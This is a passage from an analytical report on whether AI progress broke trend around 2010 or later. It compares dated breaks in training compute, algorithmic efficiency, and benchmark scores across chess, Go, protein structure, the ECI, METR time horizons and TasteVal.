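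Grace found no progress from 2008 to 2013, although one rating list dropped all its top programs by about 200 points in 2012, which suggests a change of method. A break test on chess ratings could therefore easily find a change around 2008 or 2010 caused by one program, a hardware upgrade and the way the lists were maintained.

Neural networks reached the top of computer chess between 2017 and 2020. In December 2017 DeepMind published a 100-game match in which AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a large network, beat the leading conventional program, Stockfish, with 28 wins and 72 draws. That 64% score corresponds to 100 Elo points, or two years of ordinary progress. Critics objected that the two programs ran on very different hardware. Stockfish adopted a small network for evaluating positions in 2020 and gained roughly another 100 points. Both gains were smaller than the 2008 jump.

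It is less clear whether the slope changed. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* compares versions of Stockfish from 2013 and 2021 and uses two estimates of the total gain, 379 and 631 points. That is 47 to 79 points a year, compared with 50 before. Faster computers account for 30–50% of the gain and better algorithms for the rest, which is close to the split Grace found for the earlier decades.

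The window starts four years before AlphaZero, so it mixes the two methods. Ratings may also hide an acceleration, because the strongest programs now draw most of their games, which shrinks the measured gap between them. The evidence so far shows at most a small jump in chess.

### Go

In Go, the weaker player can place extra stones on the board. The number needed for an even game measures the gap in strength, and one stone corresponds to about one amateur rank. Grace's estimate that programs improved by one stone a year rests on several sources, including the Ing Challenge, which ran until 2000 and matched the best program of the year against strong players in their early teens. The handicap at which programs could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but it also went three years without changing. Ratings from an online Go server show similar average progress from 2009 to 2013.

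In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, beat the European champion 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1. DeepMind rated the single-machine version about 960 points above the strongest commercial program, and estimated that 230 points equal one amateur rank. That version was therefore about four ranks ahead, or four years of progress at the earlier pace of one rank per year.

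Hardware explains only part of AlphaGo's 960-point lead. Grace reports that doubling a Go program's computing power added around 100 points, with diminishing returns. If AlphaGo had used eight times as much computing power as its rivals, the three doublings would account for about 300 points.

AlphaGo was four years ahead of the earlier trend, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts requires for a substantial discontinuity. The steeper slope afterwards is more striking. DeepMind's ratings rose by about 2,000 points from the AlphaGo of October 2015 to AlphaGo Zero two years later, or about 1,000 points a year, compared with about 230 a year at the earlier pace of one stone a year. These ratings come from games between versions of DeepMind's own programs, which tend to exaggerate the gaps, and the conversion to ranks was meant for amateurs. But the increase is fourfold, so the new slope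 could be overstated by a lot and still be steeper than the old one. Go is therefore a good candidate for both a jump and a slope break, dated to 2015.

Crossing the human level is not evidence of a trend break, although a break date this late is easy to confuse with the date when programs first beat the best humans. Deep Blue beat the chess world champion in 1997 with no change in the trend. AI Impacts (2020) estimates that programs took over 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman in Go, and around 50 in chess.

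### Protein structure

Every two years since 1994, groups have competed in the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). They predict three-dimensional protein structures that experimenters have determined but not yet published, so nobody can train on the answers. The main score, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100 and measures how closely the predicted positions of backbone atoms match the experimental structure. Above 50 the overall fold is usually right, and above about 90 a prediction is comparable in accuracy to an experimental structure.

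According to Guinness World Records' *Highest Score at the CASP competition*, the best median score rose from 47 in 1994 to about 60 in 2002, then stagnated until DeepMind's AlphaFold first entered in 2018. Its successor, AlphaFold2, reached 92.4 in 2020.

The organisers' history on the CASP website places the start of the acceleration earlier. For proteins that resemble a known structure, models improved more between 2014 and 2016 than in the preceding ten years. The organisers credit several causes, including better alignment with known structures and combining several known structures. For proteins that don't resemble a known structure, the gains came from methods that predict which parts of the chain touch each other.

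| Measure | 2014 | 2016 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of predicted contacts that were right, best group | 27% | 47% | 70% |
| Average score of the best models, proteins with no known relative | | 52.9 | 65.7 |

The contact scores rose by 20 points in the first two years and 23 in the next two, so most of their acceleration was under way before AlphaFold competed. The typical score for the hardest targets rose from just over 60 in 2018 to about 85 in 2020 (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*).

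The break date for protein structure prediction is 2016, 2018 or 2020, depending on the measure and on how large a change counts as a break. A formal test would need the scores from every CASP round, adjusted for the difficulty of that round's proteins. CASP takes place every two years, so even a good test could not date the break more precisely than that.

The date of the rise also depended on one team. Automatic prediction servers run by other groups performed about as well in 2020 as the best entries of 2018, so the record would probably have risen about two years later if DeepMind had not entered. Predictions of protein complexes, in which several chains fit together, improved little in 2020, but their accuracy on one measure almost doubled in 2022 after groups adapted the new methods.

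### One date for the field, or one for each domain?

| Domain | Approximate date of change | Pace before | Pace after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | 2011 for plain systems, about 2013 for the record | error falling 2–3% a year | 20% a year to 2017 |
| Image classification | 2012 | uncertain | error falling about 40% a year |
| Predicting words | 2012–2014 | slow, not measured well | 0.15–0.3 bits a year |
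| Translation | 2015 | unknown on the same test | about 3.5 BLEU points in a year |
| Go | 2015 | one stone a year | perhaps four stones a year |
| Protein structure | 2016–2020 | slow after about 2004 | contact precision up 20 points in two years |
| Chess | no clear change | 50 Elo a year | 47–79 Elo a year |

None of these changes falls in 2010, and they span most of a decade. In most cases the change came when neural networks became competitive with the best older systems in that domain. A single date for all capabilities is therefore a poor description. A better model gives each domain its own break date:

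score*ᵢ*(*t*) = *aᵢ* + *gᵢ* · *t* + *cᵢ* · max(0, *t* − *Tᵢ*)

Here *i* labels the domain, each score is on a scale suited to that domain, and *Tᵢ* is the year in which neural networks became the dominant method there. An analyst can compare this model with one that uses the same *T* for every domain.

Averaging the domains before testing for a break hides the fact that they broke at different times. If six series bend by the same amount in 2011, 2012, 2013, 2015, 2015 and 2016, their average bends a little in each of those years and looks like a smooth acceleration. A single kink fitted to the average would fall around 2013 or 2014, when little may have happened in most of the domains. The general capability indices that analysts have built since 2023 have the same problem because they average over many tests.

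The match between breaks and adoption is partly circular, though. Neural networks were used in speech recognition for decades without producing a break, and people date their "adoption" to when scores improved. To avoid this, an analyst has to define adoption without looking at scores, for instance as the first year when half of a contest's entrants used neural networks. The ImageNet entries allow such a definition, and CASP's published method descriptions might too.

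Other changes accompanied the adoption of neural networks. AlphaGo and AlphaFold came from the same well-funded company, and IBM's speech systems benefited from more data as well as from neural networks. The staggered dates are consistent with the method being decisive, but also with a large team with a large budget producing a break wherever it decides to work. Evidence from domains where small groups adopted neural networks without extra funding would help distinguish these explanations.

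### Domains that did not jump

People remember Go and protein structure because progress on them jumped, so a list drawn from memory will exaggerate how common breaks are. Grace's data on satisfiability show how strong this effect can be. In regular competitions, whose problems the organisers chose in advance, programs became 5–15% faster a year. João Marques-Silva published problems he had picked to illustrate fast progress. One took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, about 16,000 times faster. Another was still unsolved after 3,000 seconds in every year from 1994 to 2001.

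Satisfiability solvers also seemed to improve faster around 2010, but this may not be a real trend break. On one set of randomly generated problems, the time needed to solve a fairly easy problem fell 6% a year from 2007 to 2009 and 31% a year from 2009 to 2011. The leading programs did not rely on deep learning. Grace found that performance tended to improve faster on harder problems, so a change in the mix of problems can look like a change in the rate of progress. The data come from only three competitions, too few to establish whether the trend changed.

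Factoring is a cleaner control, since neural networks played no part in its records. The record grew by 5.5 digits a year, but the computing time for each record rose about ten-thousandfold after 1990. The record then grew by only 18 digits in the ten years to early 2020. If a general speed-up in computing had caused the breaks in speech, Go and protein structure, factoring should have sped up too.

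Even in CASP, the refinement category, in which groups try to improve a given model, saw little progress in 2018 and 2020. In 2020 only four methods improved their starting models on average. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suggest that the main prediction methods had absorbed the refinement step, leaving less room for improvement. A flat score can therefore mean that progress happened elsewhere, and a jump can result from a change in the test.

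To estimate fairly how often breaks occur, the list of domains must be fixed before anyone knows which ones jumped. The list could include every task that had a regular contest or a maintained benchmark in 2005, including those that researchers later abandoned. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, used a similar approach for ordinary algorithms, tracing their history through 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. Nobody appears to have done the same for AI benchmarks. Abandoned ones would be the hardest to trace, since researchers often stopped publishing scores when a domain stopped improving.

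## Comparing the break dates of inputs and capabilities

Growth in training compute sped up around 2010. Progress in speech recognition sped up within a few years, but progress in protein structure prediction did not until at least 2016, and a broad index of benchmark scores began rising faster only in 2024. The table lists every series, with inputs first, then research output, then capabilities. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) places AI models on one scale according to their scores on many benchmarks. The research organisation METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. WeirdML tests whether a model can write working machine-learning code in five attempts.

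| Series | Change | Date | Size | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, notable models | Faster | 2010 assumed; fitted lines cross in 2008–2009 | 1.5× to 4.4× a year | Change very firm; date uncertain by three years or more |
| Training compute, ten largest models | Slower | About 2018 | 6.9× to 4.2× a year | Weak; depends on the cut and on two Go programs |
| Spending per training run | Faster | As for compute | 1.1× to 3.3× a year | Inferred by subtraction |
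| Computing per dollar | None near 2010 | – | About 1.3× a year throughout | Fairly firm |
| Corporate AI investment | No lasting break | Data from 2013 | 35% a year | Cannot test 2010 |
| AI venture funding relative to other venture funding | Faster | About 2022 | 14% to 53% a year | Too few years for a test |
| US venture funding for AI | Faster | Between 2000 and 2013 | 2–5% to 46% a year | Yearly data unpublished |
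| All AI papers | Faster | About 2001 | Unknown | By inspection |
| Learning papers outside computer science | Perhaps faster | About 2009 | Unknown | By inspection |
| Deep learning's share of computer science papers | Higher | 2012 assumed | 3% to 15% | Weak; any rising series has a higher later average |
| AI patents | Faster | About 2013 | Unknown | By inspection |
| Conference attendance, researcher numbers | Unknown | Data from 2010 | – | Cannot test 2010 |
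| Speech recognition | Faster | 2011–2013 | Error falling 2–3%, then 20% a year | Moderate; partly recovery from a lull |
| Image classification | Faster | 2012 | Error falling 9%, then 40% a year | Only two earlier results |
| Object detection | Faster | 2014 | Largest gain in one year | Moderate |
| Predicting words | Faster | 2012–2014 | 0.2 bits in over a decade, then 0.15–0.3 a year | Moderate |
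| Translation | Faster | 2015 | Earlier pace unknown | Weak |
| Go | Faster | 2015 | One stone, then perhaps four a year | Fairly firm |
| Protein structure | Faster | 2016–2020 | Contact precision up 20 points in two years | Change firm; date depends on the measure |
| Chess | None clear | – | 50, then 47–79 Elo a year | Fairly firm |
| Satisfiability | Perhaps faster | About 2009 | Solving time falling 6%, then 31% a year | Three competitions |
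| Factoring | Slower | After about 2010 | 5.5, then 1.8 digits a year | Moderate |
| ECI | Faster | April 2024 | 8 to 15 points a year | Moderate |
| METR time horizons | Faster | 2023 to October 2024 | 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast | Change moderate; date disputed |
| WeirdML | None | – | – | Little early data |
| TasteVal, computing saved | Faster | December 2025 | Doubling in 14, then 3 months | Firm on this measure |
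| TasteVal, final score | None | – | Doubling in 14.6 months | Moderate |

The evidence for a break near 2010 is firm only for training compute and for spending, which is derived from compute by subtraction. The break dates for capabilities range from about 2009 to the end of 2025, and none of them is a well-supported break in 2010.

### From compute to scores

The simplest link between the two kinds of series is a fixed gain for each doubling of compute:

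score = *p* · log₂(compute) + *q*

Compute doubled about 0.56 times a year before 2010 and 2.1 times a year afterwards. If each doubling adds *p* points to the score, the score's trend should bend in the same year as compute's, and its slope should grow by a factor of about 3.8, whatever the value of *p*.

Neil Thompson and his co-authors have argued that steady gains in capability need exponentially growing inputs. Their 2020 study, which Sevilla and colleagues cite, concluded that progress in deep learning was becoming less feasible because its need for compute was growing faster than hardware was improving. Since then, developers have closed the gap by spending more.

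Few domains have a long enough record to compare with the 3.8-fold acceleration in compute. Go comes closest to that factor, with a roughly fourfold rise in the pace of improvement, but the change came five years after the one in compute. In image classification, the logarithm of the error fell 5.8 times as fast from 2012, although only two results establish the earlier pace. For speech recognition, the factor is between 7 and 11 if the baseline is the slow years from 2004 to 2013, and 1.9 if it is 1995 to 2004. A 3.8-fold acceleration would have raised the growth in chess ratings from 50 points a year to 190, but no such increase occurred.

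Some of the delay between 2010 and the capability dates may come from how people spot a kink. With *p* at one point, the score is 1.6 points above its old trend a year after the break and 4.7 points above it after three years. If yearly records typically miss the trend by two points, an observer who waits for a four-point gap will notice the change in mid-2012. Fitting a kink to the data avoids this delay, but most of the capability dates before 2024 come from looking at records.

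### Why a domain might show no kink

Before neural networks took over, chess programs did not use training compute. They relied on rules that programmers wrote and tuned, and on searching many positions during play. The computing power available for search followed the price of hardware, which had no break around 2010. The lack of a kink in chess progress is therefore what we should expect if capabilities follow inputs, as long as the input is computing power for search rather than training compute. The same applies to factoring. A fair test would compare each score with the training compute of systems in that domain, but Sevilla and colleagues' rates by field begin in 2009, too late to show the earlier trend.

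Falling returns to compute could also keep a kink in compute growth from showing up in capabilities. To cancel a 3.8-fold increase in compute growth, the gain from each doubling would have to fall to about a quarter of its old value. Error rates measured in percentage points behave like this near zero. The best evidence on returns for recent language models comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Its capability estimates rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, so each doubling appears to add the same amount. However, it could isolate the effect of compute in only three model families, each with four models that shared a training recipe. The newest family, Llama 3.1, gained the least from extra compute (a slope of 0.12, compared with 0.18 and 0.20 for the two before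 it). That could be an early sign of falling returns, or noise in a fit to four points. Ho and colleagues could not explain it.

Their formula for a benchmark score also shows how a threshold can hide a kink or create one:

score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the capability of the model, *D* is the difficulty of the benchmark, and *α* sets how sharply the score responds to the difference between them. If *α* is 3 and capability grows by one unit a year, starting two units below the benchmark's difficulty, the yearly scores are 0.2%, 5%, 50%, 95% and 99.8%. The score rises by about 5 points in the first year, 45 in each of the next two and 5 in the last, even though capability grows at a constant rate. A benchmark that was far too hard in 2010 would show the break several years late, and one that systems had nearly solved by then, such as MNIST, would not show it at all.

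### Algorithmic efficiency

Progress also comes from better algorithms, which reach the same score with less compute. On a logarithmic scale the two sources add up, so the link needs a second term:

yearly gain = *p* × (doublings of compute + doublings of efficiency)

The expected size of the kink in scores depends heavily on how fast efficiency grew before and after 2010. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed for a given capability has recently fallen about sixfold a year, or 2.6 doublings of efficiency. For the decades before 2010, the best guide is Grace's finding that better algorithms contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware.

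| Assumption about efficiency | Total doublings a year before 2010 | After 2010 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gains in either period | 0.56 | 2.1 | 3.8 |
| Sixfold a year in both periods | 3.1 | 4.7 | 1.5 |
| Equal to compute growth before, sixfold a year after | 1.1 | 4.7 | 4.2 |
| Half of compute growth before, sixfold a year after | 0.84 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

If algorithmic efficiency always grew quickly, the compute break increases the pace of progress by only half, which could easily go undetected in a short, noisy series of scores. If efficiency sped up along with compute, the trend in scores should bend more sharply than the trend in compute, and an analyst who looked only at compute would attribute to it progress that came from better algorithms.

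No existing series can show which of these happened. Most measured efficiency series for vision and language start in 2012 or later. Ho and colleagues point out that most recent benchmarks saturate within one or two years, which leaves few long records for measuring efficiency. Their own series starts in 2023.

Even the recent rate is uncertain. They first estimated how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute within each model family, a slope they call *k*, and averaged the three families to get 0.168. The capability of leading models beyond what their compute would predict grew by 0.297 units a year, which implies a gain of about 6 times a year (*e*^(0.297/0.168)). Across families, the estimate ranges from 1 to 50. Estimating the slope from all models together gives 2.7 or 3.5 times a year, depending on which models count as the frontier, and an ordinary regression on compute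 and date gives about 20. When they looked directly for later models that matched earlier ones with less compute, the yearly reductions ranged from twofold to 400-fold. As an example of how such comparisons go wrong, they note that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed similarly and used about a fifth of the compute. Treated as a monthly rate, that would be a gain of more than 200 million times a year.

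The shares of progress attributed to compute and algorithms vary less than the rates of progress. Leading models gained 0.55 units a year on the scale of Ho and colleagues, and algorithms contributed 0.297 of that, or 54%. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses an estimate that algorithms account for 46% of the growth in METR's time horizons, with a range of 31% to 71%. In both cases, "algorithms" covers everything that compute does not explain, including better data.

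### The break of 2024

Ho and colleagues also searched for a break on their capability scale. They fitted a kinked line to the models that were the most capable when released, and estimated the date of the kink from the data. The best fit puts the kink in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. The ratio is 1.95, just under the factor of two that they had chosen as the threshold for an acceleration. Adding the sparse scores from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7 and moves the kink to the middle of 2024.

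Ho and colleagues tested the method on artificial data. It usually found a real doubling within two or three months. But when the data contained no acceleration, it reported one 38% of the time on average, ranging from 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Even if the method never missed a real acceleration, a positive result would multiply the odds of one by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Ho and colleagues recommend it as a monitor that flags cases for further study.

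Epoch AI computes the ECI with the same method, so it is not an independent check. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration to April 2024, and *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports a rise from about 8 points a year to about 15. The data go back to December 2021, but Epoch AI warns that index values from before 2023 are highly uncertain. The estimated pace before the break therefore depends mainly on about 16 months of good data.

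METR's time horizons come from a separate set of tasks, so they are better corroboration, although many of the same models appear in both records. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) treats them as an application of item response theory, the statistics behind many standardised exams, with human working time as the scale of difficulty. It also stresses that a time horizon has a precise meaning only for METR's suite of tasks.

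The date of the change in time horizons is disputed, partly because analysts have split the series at different dates. METR first noticed that the doubling time had shortened from about seven months to about four in 2024. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration to October 2024. METR's more recent figures, which *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses, give a doubling time of 196 days for 2019–2025 (95% interval 162 to 223) and 131 days since 2023 (107 to 161). The intervals do not quite overlap, but the first period includes the second, so comparing them understates the change. If the models were evenly spaced and growth changed at the start of 2023, the doubling time before that date would have been about 290 days, and growth would have sped up 2.2-fold instead of 1.5-fold.

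An obvious cause for a break in 2024 is the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The first, OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, came out in September, five months after the break in the ECI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which found acceleration in three of four metrics, partly explains the gap. Its researchers fitted eight curves to the ECI, time horizons, an index of mathematics benchmarks and an index built from WeirdML. They scored each curve on how well it predicted the results of models released up to six months after the data used to fit it. For the first three metrics, the best predictions came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to the rest. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as fast as that of other models.

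If scores jumped when the trend changed, a fitted kinked line would date the break too early. Epoch AI estimates that ECI scores have grown 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. If reasoning models started three points above the old line when o1-preview was released on 12 September 2024, the two lines would cross four and a half months earlier, in late April. The actual jump may have been larger. The best non-reasoning model of June 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 130, and o1-mini scored more than 136 less than three months later. A kink in April is therefore compatible with a change in September.

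The fourth metric, WeirdML, followed a single straight line. Epoch AI suggests that WeirdML differs from the tasks companies have recently trained for because it tightly limits attempts and allows no outside tools, but notes that only about a year of the data predates reasoning models. The three metrics that accelerated concentrate on programming and mathematics, where software can check answers. Epoch AI doubts that the speed-up extends to tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

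Training compute has no break to match the one in capabilities. The compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. With *k* at 0.168, that adds 0.27 units of capability a year, both before and after April 2024. The rest of the growth that Ho and colleagues measured must have come from something else, and it rises from 0.08 to 0.42 units a year. On their definition, efficiency gains would have gone from 1.6-fold to 12-fold a year. The three family estimates of *k* give different levels, but the yearly efficiency gain rises at least fivefold with each of them.

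Some of that remainder is compute that the training series does not count, such as the much larger amount that reasoning models use for each answer. Epoch AI also lists heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the success or failure of its own attempts. These changes came within a few months of one another, so the capability data alone cannot separate their effects.

Another explanation is that the fast growth is temporary. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) splits METR's series into two S-shaped curves, one for base models and one for reasoning. In this analysis, growth from base models was fastest just after September 2024, and growth from reasoning was due to peak soon after the paper appeared. Capabilities would then level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrived. The paper judges the fit by its error on the few models it was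 fitted to, which is a weak test because a flexible curve can closely fit so few points. Epoch AI's later data still show the ECI frontier rising in a straight line two years after the first reasoning models.

### The break of December 2025

Jaffe and Sherburn found a later and sharper break in TasteVal. Their main measure is the compute multiplier, which compares how much experimental computing a human expert and a model need to reach the same result. The multiplier of leading models doubled every 14 months up to December 2025 and has doubled every 3.0 months since then. The *F* statistic peaked at 26.5 for a break on 11 December 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5.2. In the bootstrap, 48% of samples gave the same date, and most of the others gave the date of a nearby release. When they left out the two newest models, the break still appeared in 82% of samples.

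The same search finds no significant change in the trend of their other measure, the performance multiplier (p = 0.12). This measure compares the final scores of the model and the expert, ignoring how long each took, and it has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023. Between GPT-4 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model of 2025, the compute multiplier nearly tripled, from 0.03 to 0.08, while the model's final score roughly doubled, from 0.22 to 0.43 of the expert's. Between Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.5 in 2026, the compute multiplier again nearly tripled, from 0.84 to 2.30, but the final score rose by only 13%. Improvements come slowly late in a research project, so a model that ends slightly ahead of an expert may have passed the expert's final score many hours earlier. Steady gains in the final score can then look like accelerating savings in compute, which may be why the two measures disagree.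 A forecaster who wants to know how much faster research could go needs the compute multiplier.

The general speed-up of 2024 does not fully explain the break, which remained at GPT-5.2 when Jaffe and Sherburn plotted the multiplier against each model's ECI score instead of its release date. The multiplier doubled every 15.7 index points before the break and every 4.6 points after.

According to the online dashboard Globaia, METR estimated on 5 November 2026 that progress at one company, Anthropic, had about doubled. The dashboard gives only a second-hand summary, and the benchmark trend in METR's assessment uses Anthropic's own version of the ECI, so the estimate is best treated as a lead to follow up.

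### What the mismatch implies about a new regime

Perhaps a new regime began around 2010, and capabilities followed as researchers in each domain learned to use the extra compute. The timing supports this, since progress in speech, images, Go and protein structure sped up after growth in training compute did, in the years when neural networks became competitive in those domains. Chess and factoring, which did not depend on training compute, carried on as before or slowed down. The factor of about four in Go is also close to the 3.8 that the simple link predicts. Unlike the other readings, this one implies that the break in each domain's scores should come after the break in that domain's own compute, and that domains with larger increases in compute should show larger breaks. Testing this would require a separate compute series for each domain, which nobody has assembled. The 2024 break does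 not fit this reading well, because capabilities changed when training compute did not.

It is also possible that only spending changed, with hardware improving no faster after 2010 and developers buying more of it. Each doubling of compute would then have always raised capabilities by about the same amount, and the 2010 break would reflect larger budgets rather than a change in how progress works. Plotting scores against the logarithm of compute instead of the date would test this. The bend should disappear if only spending changed, but remain if neural networks made each doubling more effective. If only spending changed, progress in capabilities should also slow to roughly its pre-2010 pace when budgets stop growing, because compute will then grow only as fast as hardware improves. If algorithmic progress had also sped up permanently, progress in capabilities would slow but stay well above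 that pace.

The objection that 2010 is just one break among several has the most support in the table. Growth in the number of papers picked up around 2001, progress in speech recognition slowed after 2004, growth in frontier training compute may have slowed around 2018, and progress sped up on benchmark scores in 2024 and on experiment design in 2025. Several of these changes came from methods unrelated to the rise in compute. If breaks are this common, the growth rate since 2010 is a poor basis for a long forecast, because another break is likely within the forecast period. On this reading, a search for multiple breaks in any long series should find some well before 2010, about as often as after it, whereas the single-regime readings predict a cluster after 2010 and few before. But such searches also find breaks that aren't real. At the 38% false-alarm rate that Ho and colleagues measured,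 four independent series with no real break would produce at least one false break 85% of the time. Researchers also collect more data on recent years, so they find more breaks there.

Finally, growth may have accelerated gradually, and every date in the table may be an artefact of fitting a sharp break to a smooth curve. Epoch AI raised this possibility for compute. In capabilities, the staggered break dates would also make any average across domains bend smoothly, and Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a web summary of the paper, says that real accelerations may be more continuous than a single break. A result from climate statistics supports this explanation. *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends* (2026) proves that if the true trend is a smooth curve such as a quadratic, the standard test for a break will almost surely reject a straight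 line once the series is long enough.

Gradual acceleration also makes AI progress harder to monitor. Anthropic's safety threshold for automated research, for instance, refers to double the rate of progress that the company would expect without significant help from AI. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) points out that if the analyst keeps updating the baseline, continuous acceleration raises it too, and the break may never appear however much faster progress becomes. Fixing the baseline period in advance avoids this problem.

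The gradual reading can be distinguished from the others by whether the estimated break date moves as data accumulate. When two straight lines are fitted to evenly spaced points on a smooth quadratic curve, the best split is at the middle of the record. The data of Ho and colleagues run from the start of 2023 to late 2025, so the middle is June 2024, two months from the break they found. TasteVal fits the pattern less well, since its break came ten months after the middle of its record, though its points are not evenly spaced because most of its models date from 2026. The ECI has followed a straight line since September 2024, which also counts against a steady acceleration. Repeating the search by Ho and colleagues on data to the end of 2026 would be more decisive. A real break should stay in 2024, whereas under gradual acceleration the estimated date should move to about the start of 2025.
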